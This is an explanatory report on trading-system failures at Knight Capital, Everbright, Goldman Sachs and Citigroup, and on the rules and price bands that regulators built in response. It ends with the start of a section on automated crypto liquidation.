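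Knight's staff could have found the problem before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From 8:01, the router was handling pre-market orders, which produced automatic e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30, a group of employees had received 97 of them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. Anyone who remembered that Knight had retired Power Peg years earlier could also have taken "disabled" as a sign that nothing was wrong.

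After the opening, the unwanted shares piled up in the 33 Account, an internal account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a parent order. Knight had set a $2 million position limit on the account. If the final positions of about $6.65 billion built up at an even rate, they passed that limit in the first second. But Knight had not connected the limit to any automatic control, so the router kept trading.

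Senior staff saw a large position growing in the account when the market opened. They were using PMON, Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, which showed positions but not limits. Users had to remember each limit to realise that Knight had exceeded it. PMON sent no automatic alerts, and in heavy trading it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the total came from.

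The router had one price check, which kept an order's limit price within 9.5% of the best quote at the time the parent order arrived. The check did not cover orders that Knight received before the opening for the exchange's opening auction, which included the 212 customer orders. Even if it had covered them, it would have been a weak defence, because a price limit stops runaway buying only after the price has moved that far, and most of the 154 stocks moved by less.

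Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt at a repair, they removed the newly deployed code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because the flag went back to its old meaning on those servers and further customer orders started Power Peg there as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

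One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded a limit on profit and loss. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and sent out live quotes based on it on Monday morning, losing nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send orders by mistake. In its compliance reviews, it likewise listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

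In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. By then it had merged with another trading firm, GETCO. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first under the market access rule, which has required brokers since 2010 to control the risks of the orders they send to market.

The SEC believed that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident. In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, Varma, a finance professor, saw the missed server as perhaps the least serious of three failures. He thought the worst was the untested change in 2005, and he also criticised the 2003 decision to leave unused code in place. Both came before the market access rule, and he suspected that the SEC had added a long list of other complaints to get around this.

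He particularly objected to the complaint that SMARS had too few checks of its own. He argued that code that can be called only by other code does not normally repeat that code's checks, just as the routines in a program don't each ask the customer for a password. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because Knight's earlier checks could establish that the 212 customer orders were valid, which they were, but the fault arose inside the router. The router was the last program before the market, so a check had to examine its output. The SEC gave the example of a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those that entered it, which would have caught an order for 300 shares that had already bought 3,000.

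### Everbright's 24 baskets of shares

Everbright Securities was China's fifth-largest brokerage by market value, according to Beijing Review (2013). One of its departments used the firm's own money for arbitrage between an exchange-traded fund and the 180 Shanghai shares in the fund's index. When the fund cost more than the shares, the department's software bought the shares, exchanged them for units of the fund and sold the units. A person decided when to trade, and the software placed the orders.

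On 16 August 2013, an Everbright trader had a spending limit of 80 million yuan (about $13 million), which a colleague had entered in the system before trading began. These details come from Everbright's own inquiry, as described in Zhang Qiang's university teaching case on the incident, *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*. The trader sent three groups of orders that morning, none for more than 2 million yuan. Then, in the two seconds after 11:05:08, the software unexpectedly generated 26,082 market orders. They totalled 23.4 billion yuan, almost 300 times the limit, and 7.27 billion yuan's worth traded.

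Ouyang Liangyi, a finance professor at Peking University, gives the most specific account of the cause in *光大乌龙指*. According to Ouyang, the trader wanted to place some orders again and asked a programmer how the "re-order" button worked. The programmer pressed it as a demonstration. The button should have bought 24 individual stocks, but a wrong function call made the software buy 24 complete baskets of the fund's shares, at roughly 1 billion yuan each. Everbright had never tested the button, and the system had been in use for less than a month.

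Because of a second fault, the part of the software that sent orders to the exchange did not properly check market orders against the available money, so the 80 million yuan limit did not stop them. The firm's risk managers could not step in either, because Everbright had left this department outside their monitoring system.

Everbright's president, Xu Haoming, had given a different explanation two days after the incident. According to Beijing Review, he said that the system received no confirmation of an 80 million yuan order placed at 11:02 and therefore repeated it. That fault would have been similar to Knight's. But the company's inquiry put the 11:02 orders at no more than 2 million yuan. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) blamed what WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe* calls "program call errors and quota control failure", which agrees with Ouyang's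 version. Some doubt remains, because Zhang also reports that investigators found Everbright's programmers had altered the software four times during the following night.

The Shanghai Composite Index rose 5.96% in about two minutes. Rumours of good news spread, and other investors started buying too. The Shanghai Stock Exchange noticed the burst of orders within a minute or so and telephoned Everbright, but the exchange's rules gave it no reason to reject them. In the *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*, exchange officials explained that every order had been valid in price and size, and that the trades looked much the same on the exchange's computers as 100,000 Everbright customers each buying 70,000 yuan of shares.

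The exchange let the trades stand because Chinese law barred it from changing the results of trades made under its rules. Cancelling them would also have hurt the investors who had sold at the high prices.

Everbright now held 7.27 billion yuan of unwanted shares, which Chinese rules did not allow it to sell the same day. In the early afternoon, its managers began exchanging some of the shares for fund units, which they could sell, and selling index futures to protect against a fall. They did this before the company admitted, at about 2:20 p.m., that its system had caused the morning's rise. At 12:42 p.m., a company officer had still been denying it. The index then gave up its gains, and Ouyang estimates that ordinary investors who had bought at the top lost more than 4%.

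The CSRC treated the afternoon trades before the announcement as insider trading, and most of the punishment was for them. CNNMoney's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013) reported that the regulator confiscated the 87.2 million yuan Everbright had made on these trades and fined it five times that amount, for a total of 523 million yuan ($85.7 million). *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (Cai, 2013) reported that four managers were also banned from the financial markets for life. One of them, Yang Jianbo, the head of the department, sued the regulator and lost in a Beijing court, according to Asian Legal Business.

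### Goldman Sachs's one-dollar options

Four days after Everbright's error, Goldman Sachs made one in the American options market. A standard share option gives its owner the right to buy or sell 100 shares at a fixed price. Goldman kept an internal list of options trades, called axes, that it was willing to make with its clients. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a lawyer's summary of the case, an axe was meant to stay inside Goldman's matching system until a suitable client order arrived and the two could go to an exchange together.

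On 20 August 2013, after Goldman introduced new software for this matching, a configuration error turned the axes into live orders priced at $1. The SEC (2015) found that Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders to exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began. All were for options on shares and funds whose ticker symbols start with the letters I to K, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015).

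A price of $1 is reasonable for some options, but an order to sell an option worth $5 a share at that price gives away $400 on each contract. Goldman's staff noticed the problem before the market opened and began to cancel the orders, but too late for many of them. About 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares, traded within minutes of the opening.

Goldman, unlike Knight, had an automatic control that could have stopped its software. The control blocked options messages when they left the firm too quickly, but an employee who monitored the trading systems repeatedly lifted the blocks before the market opened and for two minutes afterward. (Goldman called these blocks circuit breakers, a term that usually means a pause in trading across a market.) Stempel reported for Reuters that the employee believed he had the authority to lift them and that nobody objected. Goldman had written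 policies on lifting the blocks, but not everyone responsible for the blocks had seen or understood the policies.

Goldman also checked prices much more loosely before the opening than during the day. Its daytime checks would have held back thousands of the $1 orders. The SEC separately criticised the firm for calculating its use of capital only every 30 minutes, with no automatic cut-off if it exceeded its limit. Knight's entire incident had lasted 45 minutes. Goldman paid $7 million in June 2015 without admitting or denying the findings.

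| | Knight | Everbright | Goldman Sachs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm wanted | Fill 212 small customer orders | Buy 24 stocks | Hold offers until a client order matched |
| Fault | Old routine that no longer counted its trades | Wrong function call | Configuration error that made the offers live at $1 |
| Amount traded | 397 million shares | 7.27 billion yuan of shares | 1.5 million options contracts |
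| Control that failed | $2 million limit with no automatic effect | 80 million yuan limit that the software did not enforce | Automatic block that an employee lifted |
| Loss | Over $460 million | 194 million yuan, by the firm's first estimate | About $38 million |
| Sanction | $12 million | 523 million yuan and four lifetime bans, for insider trading | $7 million |

Goldman's loss could have been as large as Knight's. The Star reported a possible loss of $500 million, but the exchanges then cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under their rules on clearly erroneous trades. These rules helped Goldman because its prices were plainly wrong. The New York exchange cancelled Knight's trades only if they were at least 30% away from the opening price, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's comparison of past incidents. Only 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10%, so most of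 Knight's trades must have stood.

The Shanghai exchange distinguished errors in price, which outsiders can quickly spot, from errors in quantity, which look like real demand. It counted Knight's case as a price error, but the SEC's findings suggest it was an error in quantity. The router bought and sold the right shares for its customers but didn't stop, and this caused the strange prices. Knight's error was therefore much like Everbright's, since both firms sent valid orders whose total quantity was absurd.

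### Whether any of the instructions was ambiguous

All three firms had clear goals. At Knight, a clerk filling a customer's order for 300 shares would have known to stop after buying them. Everbright's trader wanted 24 stocks, and Goldman's staff knew not to execute an axe until a client wanted to trade. A competent stranger could have started on any of these requests without asking a question. The three cases therefore look like faulty implementations, which more carefully written goals would not have prevented.

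Knight's flag is the best evidence for the opposite view. For several days, the value "yes" had two meanings in one router, and an order that carried it could start either of two routines depending on which server received it. This comes close to an unclear reference. The failed repair strengthens the argument, because when staff removed the new code from seven servers, they changed what the flag meant there without changing any orders. If Knight had created a new flag for the new program, the eighth server would not have started Power Peg.

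But the reused flag explains only why Power Peg ran, not why the loss was so large. With a working counter, the old routine would have filled the customers' orders by an outdated method and then stopped, and the consequences might have been minor. The loss required the reused flag, the missed server and the broken counter together. Only the flag was ambiguous, and it was an internal label that no customer or trader saw. Anyone who had worked on the new code could have explained what "yes" was supposed to mean. Knight's case is therefore mainly one of faulty implementation, with an ambiguous symbol as one of its causes.

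Knight's flag is a better example of ambiguity than Everbright's error, because two pieces of Knight's code, both in service at the same time, gave the flag different meanings. At Everbright, the trader meant 24 stocks, but the function that ran processed the number as 24 baskets. This could also be called ambiguity, but then almost any bug would count, because a bug is a difference between what a programmer meant and what the computer did.

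Goldman had stated the condition that a client order had to match, and had built its matching system around it. The configuration error later removed this condition, so the orders reached the exchanges without it, much as if the term had been omitted from the start.

The Everbright programmer seems to have pressed the right button, and the CSRC's first inquiry found no operating mistake. The incident is nevertheless popularly known in Chinese as *wulongzhi*, the equivalent of "fat finger", traders' slang for a typing error. Ouyang uses the term in his title and calls the incident mainly a human error, but he means the executives who let the department use an untested function and work outside the firm's risk controls.

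The clearest candidate for an omitted term at Everbright is in the department's rules for its human traders. According to Zhang, these rules required traders to hedge whenever a system fault caused abnormal trades, and the trader followed them by selling about 250 futures contracts before the lunch break. The rule as Zhang quotes it has no condition about informing the market first. A competent stranger might well have asked whether to hedge before or after announcing the error. The CSRC counted the much larger sales that managers ordered over lunch as insider trading, but not the morning's sales.

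## Rules on trading pauses and order checks, and Citigroup's 2022 error

Knight Capital and Goldman Sachs both paid penalties under a rule that the SEC adopted in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. Over the next decade, American and European regulators added more rules. Some of these rules make firms check their orders before sending them to an exchange, and others make exchanges pause trading when prices move too fast. The order checks were tested in May 2022, when a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest.

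### Checks inside firms and exchanges

The US Market Access Rule covers brokers that can send orders directly to American stock and options markets. Each broker must set credit or capital limits for itself and for every customer, and reject any order that would exceed them. It must also reject orders that look like duplicates or fall outside its limits on price and size. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

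These checks work well against mistaken inputs and runaway code, because they can reject a number that is too big, whatever caused the error. They help less when a program's objective omits a term. The fund company's program in 2010 sold futures, which the rule doesn't cover, but its orders would probably have passed such checks anyway, because the program split the sale into small child orders and the parent order was a hedge that the company could afford.

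The European Union's equivalent is part of MiFID II, a broad law on financial markets that took effect in January 2018. Lawyers call its detailed rules on algorithmic trading RTS 6, or in full, as Katten's *FCA Findings Following UK Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* notes, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup, from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial markets, summarises the main duties:

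- A firm must check the price, value and volume of its orders before they go to market, and limit how many messages its programs send.
- It must test its systems before using them and monitor its trading in real time.
- It must run automated surveillance for market manipulation.
- It must have a kill switch.
- It must assess its own compliance every year.

Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), which the SEC adopted in 2014, applies to exchanges, clearing houses, some other trading venues and the processors that publish combined price feeds. These organisations must test their systems, plan for breakdowns and report serious faults to the SEC. The regulation is therefore relevant to cases like the late price reports of May 2010, but it doesn't cover an ordinary broker's order router. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal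 in 2025.

In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, a single rule for automated trading in futures. It would have required order checks by the trading firm, the firm that clears its trades and the exchange. It would also have made trading firms keep their source code where the CFTC could inspect it without a subpoena. The firms objected strongly to that clause, and the CFTC softened it in 2016. In 2020 the commission withdrew the proposal and instead adopted three general principles for exchanges. These require exchanges to have rules to prevent and detect disruption from electronic trading, check orders before executing them, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

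| Rule | Who must comply | Failures it can catch | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Access Rule | US brokers in stocks and options | Mistaken inputs, runaway code | In force |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | US stock exchanges and other trading venues | Any failure that moves a share price far and fast | In force, with new overnight bands due in December |
| Regulation SCI | Exchanges, clearing houses, data processors | Faulty implementation in the market's own systems | In force, without the extension to large brokers |
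| Regulation AT | Futures traders, clearing firms, exchanges | Mistaken inputs, faulty implementation | Never took effect |
| MiFID II and RTS 6 | Firms that trade by algorithm in the EU, and in Britain under its own version | Mistaken inputs, faulty implementation, some conflicting interests | In force |

### How the price bands work

The Limit Up-Limit Down plan was a response to the trades at one cent and $100,000 a share in May 2010. The exchanges' first remedy, in June 2010, was a circuit breaker that paused trading in a stock for five minutes after its price had moved 10% within five minutes, so a bad trade had to happen before the pause could begin. Limit Up-Limit Down, which began in April 2013 and became permanent in 2019, prevents trades outside a price range that moves with the market.

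The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) defines the reference price as the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It changes only when the new average differs from the current one by at least 1%, and no more than once every 30 seconds. The upper and lower bands are a fixed percentage above and below the reference price.

| Previous closing price | Larger stocks and heavily traded funds (Tier 1) | Other stocks and funds (Tier 2) |
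|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day, the percentages double for all Tier 1 securities and for the cheaper Tier 2 ones.

For a large company with a reference price of $25.00, the bands are $23.75 and $26.25, and nobody may trade outside them. If heavy selling uses up every bid down to $23.75 and the lowest ask falls to that price, the stock enters a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds. If a buyer takes the shares on offer at $23.75, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the company pauses trading for five minutes and reopens it with an auction. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states, and about 11% of them led to a pause, for a total of 10,763 pauses, or an average of 43 per trading day.

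The bands effectively give every order a price limit, even if the sender didn't set one. Had they been in place in May 2010, an investor whose stop order had turned into a market order could have sold Accenture shares for about $38 or waited through a trading pause, but could not have sold them for a cent.

The bands still allow large price changes. If a share's reference price is $20.00, a market sell order can fill every bid down to $19.00 without leaving a 5% band. The bands also move with the average price over the past five minutes, so they may not stop a gradual change. If a faulty program pushes a stock up by 0.5% a minute, the average trails the current price by only 1% to 3%, and the stock never reaches its upper band. After 45 minutes, the length of Knight's incident, the stock would be 25% more expensive. Researchers have since simulated crashes that would not trigger such bands.

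A second set of circuit breakers stops the whole market. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) gives the thresholds, which are based on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These breakers stopped the market on four days in March 2020.

Until late 2026, the price bands applied only between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m. each day. Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026) reported that NYSE Arca, a New York exchange, planned to start trading 23 hours a day on 6 December. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) therefore approved temporary bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. These are much wider than the daytime bands. They are set 20% above and below the day's closing price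 or the last sale before 7:45 p.m., whichever gives more room. For any stock that closed at $1 or more, they are also at least $3 from that price, so a $10 share can trade between $7 and $13.

These overnight bands don't move with the market, and reaching one doesn't trigger an automatic pause. The listing exchange can choose to halt a stock, which then stays closed until the overnight session ends. The SEC reasons that more buyers and sellers will be present by then. An owner who leaves a trading program running overnight will have a price limit, but it could allow a loss of a fifth or more before taking effect.

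### 24 August 2015

The bands were first severely tested on Monday 24 August 2015, after share prices had fallen in several countries. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the summary of an SEC staff research note on that morning. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35, but by 9:40 it had risen back above its opening price. In the first 15 minutes, more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 traded at least 10% below their previous close.

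Sellers were sending far more orders than usual into a thin market. For the largest companies, the orders waiting near the best price were less than 30% of their normal size for that time of day. For exchange-traded products, which are mostly exchange-traded funds, they were less than 10%.

Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. The other 220 were in ordinary shares and other securities. Four out of five exchange-traded products had no pauses.

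Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but on 24 August they often couldn't tell what those shares were worth. The New York Stock Exchange opens some stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 stocks it lists. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, testified that some funds had traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, Markets Media reported.

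Late openings can't fully explain the discounts. In *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, Nadig (2015) points out that a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 had as large a discount as one tracking the S&P 500. The Nasdaq-100 fund owns no shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and all the Nasdaq stocks had opened on time.

The shares in the S&P 500 had fallen by about 8% at their latest trade prices, but the market-wide circuit breakers didn't trigger because the published index was down only 5.2%. Its publisher uses prices from each company's main exchange, so the index still included Friday's closing price for any New York stock that hadn't yet opened there. The rule specified the published index, so the instruction wasn't ambiguous to a computer. But the index had stopped measuring what the rule was meant to track, much as trading volume had stopped measuring liquidity in May 2010.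 It is less clear whether a halt would have helped. SPY had recovered past its opening price by 9:40, and a 15-minute halt that began near the low would have delayed that recovery.

### Whether pauses delay a recovery

A similar objection applies to the single-stock pauses. SEC staff found that 60% of the pauses on 24 August came while prices were rising from their lows, and Nadig expected the regulator to reconsider whether upward moves should cause pauses. A pause during a recovery stops investors from buying an underpriced security. It also leaves arbitrageurs without a current price, which makes them less willing to trade related securities.

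The calculation can produce this result. Suppose a fund falls from $50 to $40 within minutes, and the average of the last five minutes' trades is $42. In 2015 the band for a large fund was 10% either side of that average during the first 15 minutes of trading, so nobody could pay more than $46.20. A buyer who bid $48, correctly thinking the fund was worth that much, would have set off a pause.

InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reported that some market participants thought five-minute pauses were too short for the underlying shares to settle, so some thinly traded securities reopened and almost immediately stopped trading again. A longer pause would help if prices needed time to settle, but would do more harm than a short one if they were already recovering.

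In 2016 the exchanges corrected a defect in how they set the reference price for a security with no opening trade. The old rule used the midpoint of the first bid and ask. With a bid of $30 and an ask of $50, the reference price was $40 and the upper band was $44, even if the fund had previously closed at $50 and was still worth nearly that much. The amended rule uses the previous close instead. Fortune (2016) reported that the SEC hoped this would prevent pauses unrelated to volatility. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that pauses became more than 75% less frequent after the change. Poor reference prices had probably caused many of the earlier pauses.

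The best evidence for the bands comes from Hughes, Ritter and Zhang (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*. They counted large price moves that quickly reversed, and found fewer under the plan than before single-stock limits existed. They also found some evidence that the plan improved on the simple circuit breakers of 2010.

*“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, by SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017), was less encouraging. It found no overall fall in cancelled trades, its proxy for obvious errors, compared with the earlier circuit breakers. It did find that prices tended to return to their earlier range after a pause. This suggests that many pauses followed a temporary shortage of orders, which is the situation they are meant for. It doesn't prove that the pauses brought prices back, since prices also recovered in 2010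 in stocks that had no such protection.

Both studies compare different periods, and markets change over time for many reasons. Still, a band blocks the very worst trades by design, and Hughes and his colleagues found the expected drop in reversals. The objection was right about the opening reference price, and the exchanges corrected that problem. It may still be right about recoveries, because the bands remain equally wide in both directions.

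### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Price bands limit the damage after an order has reached the market, but Citigroup's error shows what can go wrong before then. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, the bank's London brokerage received a request to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a world share index. Buying the contracts would expose the brokerage to a fall in share prices, so a trader started to hedge by selling $58 million of European shares.

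The order system had two fields for the size of such a trade: "Notional", in dollars, and "Quantity", in units of the chosen index. The trader typed 58 million into the Quantity field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of orders in 349 stocks with a notional value of $444 billion.

The trader checked the result in a field that was wrong that morning. The FCA's notice and the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, both identify the field as "ValAtBM", short for value at benchmark. It normally shows the quantity multiplied by the index's price at the previous close. The data feed for that price was unavailable, so the software used −1 instead, and the field showed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, which may not have looked odd on a sell order, this was the number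 the trader expected. Several other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

The error was a mistaken input, because the trader had a definite amount in mind and entered something else. It slightly resembled an unclear reference because 58 million could mean dollars or index units, and a faulty display showed the same digits for both in the field that should have distinguished them. But once the trader had entered the order, the software had an unambiguous instruction to sell $444 billion of shares.

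### What each check stopped

The basket went through the order system and then through CitiSmart, which runs Citigroup's execution algorithms. The FCA's notice has enough detail to make a count at each stage.

| Stage | Stocks | Notional value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
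| Accepted by the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The table shows why the regulators seem to disagree about how much reached the algorithm. The Prudential Regulation Authority gives $196 billion, the value of the orders generated for CitiSmart. The FCA's announcement of its fine gives $189 billion, which leaves out seven orders that CitiSmart rejected because data were missing or markets were closed for the holiday. In all, Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion before the algorithm began.

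At 8:56 a.m., the order system showed the trader a window with 711 warnings, of which only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could override 646 of the warnings, called soft blocks, but not the other 65, called hard blocks. Given the choice to cancel everything or override the soft blocks, the trader overrode them without scrolling through the list.

The hard blocks applied to each stock separately and stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. Fifty-eight orders exceeded at least one limit, but most passed because the average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion. In the basket the trader had meant to enter, the average order would have been about $166,000, or roughly 1/12,000 of the $2 billion limit.

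Citigroup had no hard block on the total value of a basket in London. Its New York desk had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The same block in London would have cancelled the entire order. A hard limit on the size of each order relative to the stock's average daily trading volume would also have cancelled it. In London, Citigroup applied such a limit, set at 95%, to orders that went directly to an exchange, but not to those that went through an algorithm.

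The basket triggered a soft block on total value, which was set at $100 million. But the system couldn't calculate the total without the missing market data, so the warning showed only that the total was unavailable. The trader would also have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to find the warning.

A final window showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm them. This is the hardest part of the incident to blame on poor information, because the figure shown was roughly correct and more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended. The trader may have treated the window as a routine step, having already seen a first window full of warnings and a field that seemed to confirm the intended amount.

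The algorithm then worked as intended. It was designed to spread each sale over the rest of the day in proportion to the stock's usual trading volume, so it began with small child orders. Because of this pace and the suspensions, Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion in 14 minutes, less than 1% of what the algorithm had accepted. A program designed to take every available bid at once could have sold far more.

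Four automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders while they were trading. One control suspended an order if the stock's price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this limit from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA concluded that a 5% limit would have suspended more orders and reduced the total sold.

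### Why the monitoring teams missed it

The people assigned to watch for such errors also missed this one. The team that monitored the bank's own algorithmic orders was on scheduled leave, and at 8:48 it handed over to a desk that normally looked after clients' orders. Within ten minutes, that desk received 284 alerts about orders above $25 million but did not pass them on. When European share prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions, called other trading desks and searched the news for the cause.

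A separate risk team was supposed to look for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team sent an e-mail at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket. It received no answer and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error by accident at 9:07, while checking the bank's risk system to make sure a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The system should have shown that Citigroup had a $1.075 billion bet on rising share prices. Instead it showed an $800 million bet on falling prices, which was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it.

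By then, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% from its previous close, although the fall lasted only a few minutes. The incident cost Citigroup $48 million. In May 2024, the FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. According to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers that advised on the case, this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

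Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup introduced a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London, cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million, and set the price-movement control back to 5%. A $4 billion limit would have stopped this basket at once, but it would still let through an order almost 70 times the size the trader intended.

### Earlier errors at Citigroup

The Prudential Regulation Authority also described several smaller incidents. In May 2018, a client wanted to move its holdings from another bank to Citigroup. For one of the stocks, this meant buying and selling the same 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price. The trader entered the orders "At Market Price", with no price limit. That seemed harmless because Citigroup would buy and sell the shares at the same price.

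The exchange rejected both orders because each was worth more than its €20 million maximum. Staff on the desk that handled rejections saw only the buy order and didn't know about the matching sale, so they split the purchase in two and sent 2 million shares to the closing auction. The sale never reached the auction, and Citigroup's unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price of a stock that normally traded about 2.3 million shares a day. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

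This loss is a better example of an omitted term than the 2022 error. The trader wanted both orders to trade together, but neither order contained that condition, and the person who resent one of them had no way to know about it. A price limit would have reduced the loss but would not have supplied the missing condition. Citigroup responded by requiring a senior manager's approval for orders without a price limit.

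In May 2021, a software fault made Citigroup generate child orders in a single stock at about 600 a second, and it had generated more than a million before technical staff cancelled the parent order. Citigroup had tried to switch off one duplicated check, but a bug also switched off the control against repeated orders. As at Knight, the implementation was faulty, and a change to one part of the system disabled a safeguard elsewhere. The exchange noticed the problem first because the disabled control could not send an alert.

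Soft blocks also seemed to have become routine. In November 2020, a trader closed a warning about price limits and later explained that traders often saw it because of problems with market data. That time the warning was correct, because a software update had wrongly applied price limits to the firm's own orders, which slowed the trade and caused a minor loss. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported three months earlier that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks.

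A soft block is useful when an unusual order may be legitimate, since a hard block would stop that order too. But it relies on the trader to consider each warning, which becomes less likely as false warnings accumulate. On 2 May 2022, Citigroup had only soft blocks on the total value of the basket, the measure that would have exposed the error. The regulators criticised the missing hard block and the window that let a trader dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click.

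### What the rules ask about an algorithm's purpose

All these checks concern the size, price or frequency of orders, or the reliability of the systems that send them. The Market Access Rule requires limits on credit, price and size, but doesn't require a broker to record what a customer's program is meant to achieve. The price bands apply equally to a hedge, a bet and a typing error. Regulation SCI covers whether an exchange's systems work. Even Regulation AT's source-code clause would mainly have shown regulators how a program worked, which isn't always enough to establish what its owner wanted.

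The European rules come closer to requiring firms to state what their algorithms are meant to do. Under MiFID II, a regulator may ask a firm to describe the nature of its algorithmic strategies. RTS 6 requires firms to test that an algorithm doesn't behave in an unintended manner, which they can do only if somebody has decided what it is intended to do. The regulation sets no standard for how precisely the firm must state that intention.

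In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market, although some tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. Many kept an inventory that listed each algorithm's owner and markets and described its objective in words. The FCA listed such descriptions as good practice, but the review created no new requirements. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) later disclosed that two of the firms had to give the regulator formal assurances about their compliance.

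Regulating by a limit on total value makes sense because it can stop a mistyped order, a program stuck in a loop or an instruction without a price, and nobody has to work out the purpose of the trade first. But the limit has to be high enough for the largest legitimate order, so it can let through large mistakes in small orders.

Citigroup's algorithm spread the order over the day as it was supposed to, so a description of its objective would not have helped. The relevant purpose was the trader's, which was to offset part of a $1.075 billion exposure. An automatic comparison of the basket with that exposure would have shown at 8:56 that $444 billion was more than any hedge could require. Citigroup's risk system held the necessary information, but nobody made the comparison until the trader looked at the screen 11 minutes later.

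## Automatic liquidation in crypto markets, 2017 to 2025

The American price bands and the Market Access Rule cover shares and options, but not cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. Crypto exchanges operate day and night, and many lend to their customers. When a loan looks unsafe, a program automatically sells the borrower's assets. Between 2017 and 2025, such programs sold ether for ten cents, bought it at 250 times its market price and auctioned it for almost nothing. The software mostly followed its rules, but those rules omitted important considerations.

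### What a liquidation rule has to specify

Trading on margin means trading with borrowed money or assets. The borrower leaves other assets with the lender as collateral. If the collateral loses too much value, the lender sells it to recover the loan, which is called liquidation. Crypto lenders automate this with a program that reads prices from a feed, often called an oracle, and compares each borrower's collateral with the debt.

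The simplest rule is "sell the collateral when its value falls below the debt". Most lenders act a little earlier to leave a safety margin, but the rule is incomplete either way:

- It doesn't specify whose price determines the value.
- It sets no minimum price for the sale.
- It doesn't cover what happens if nobody bids.

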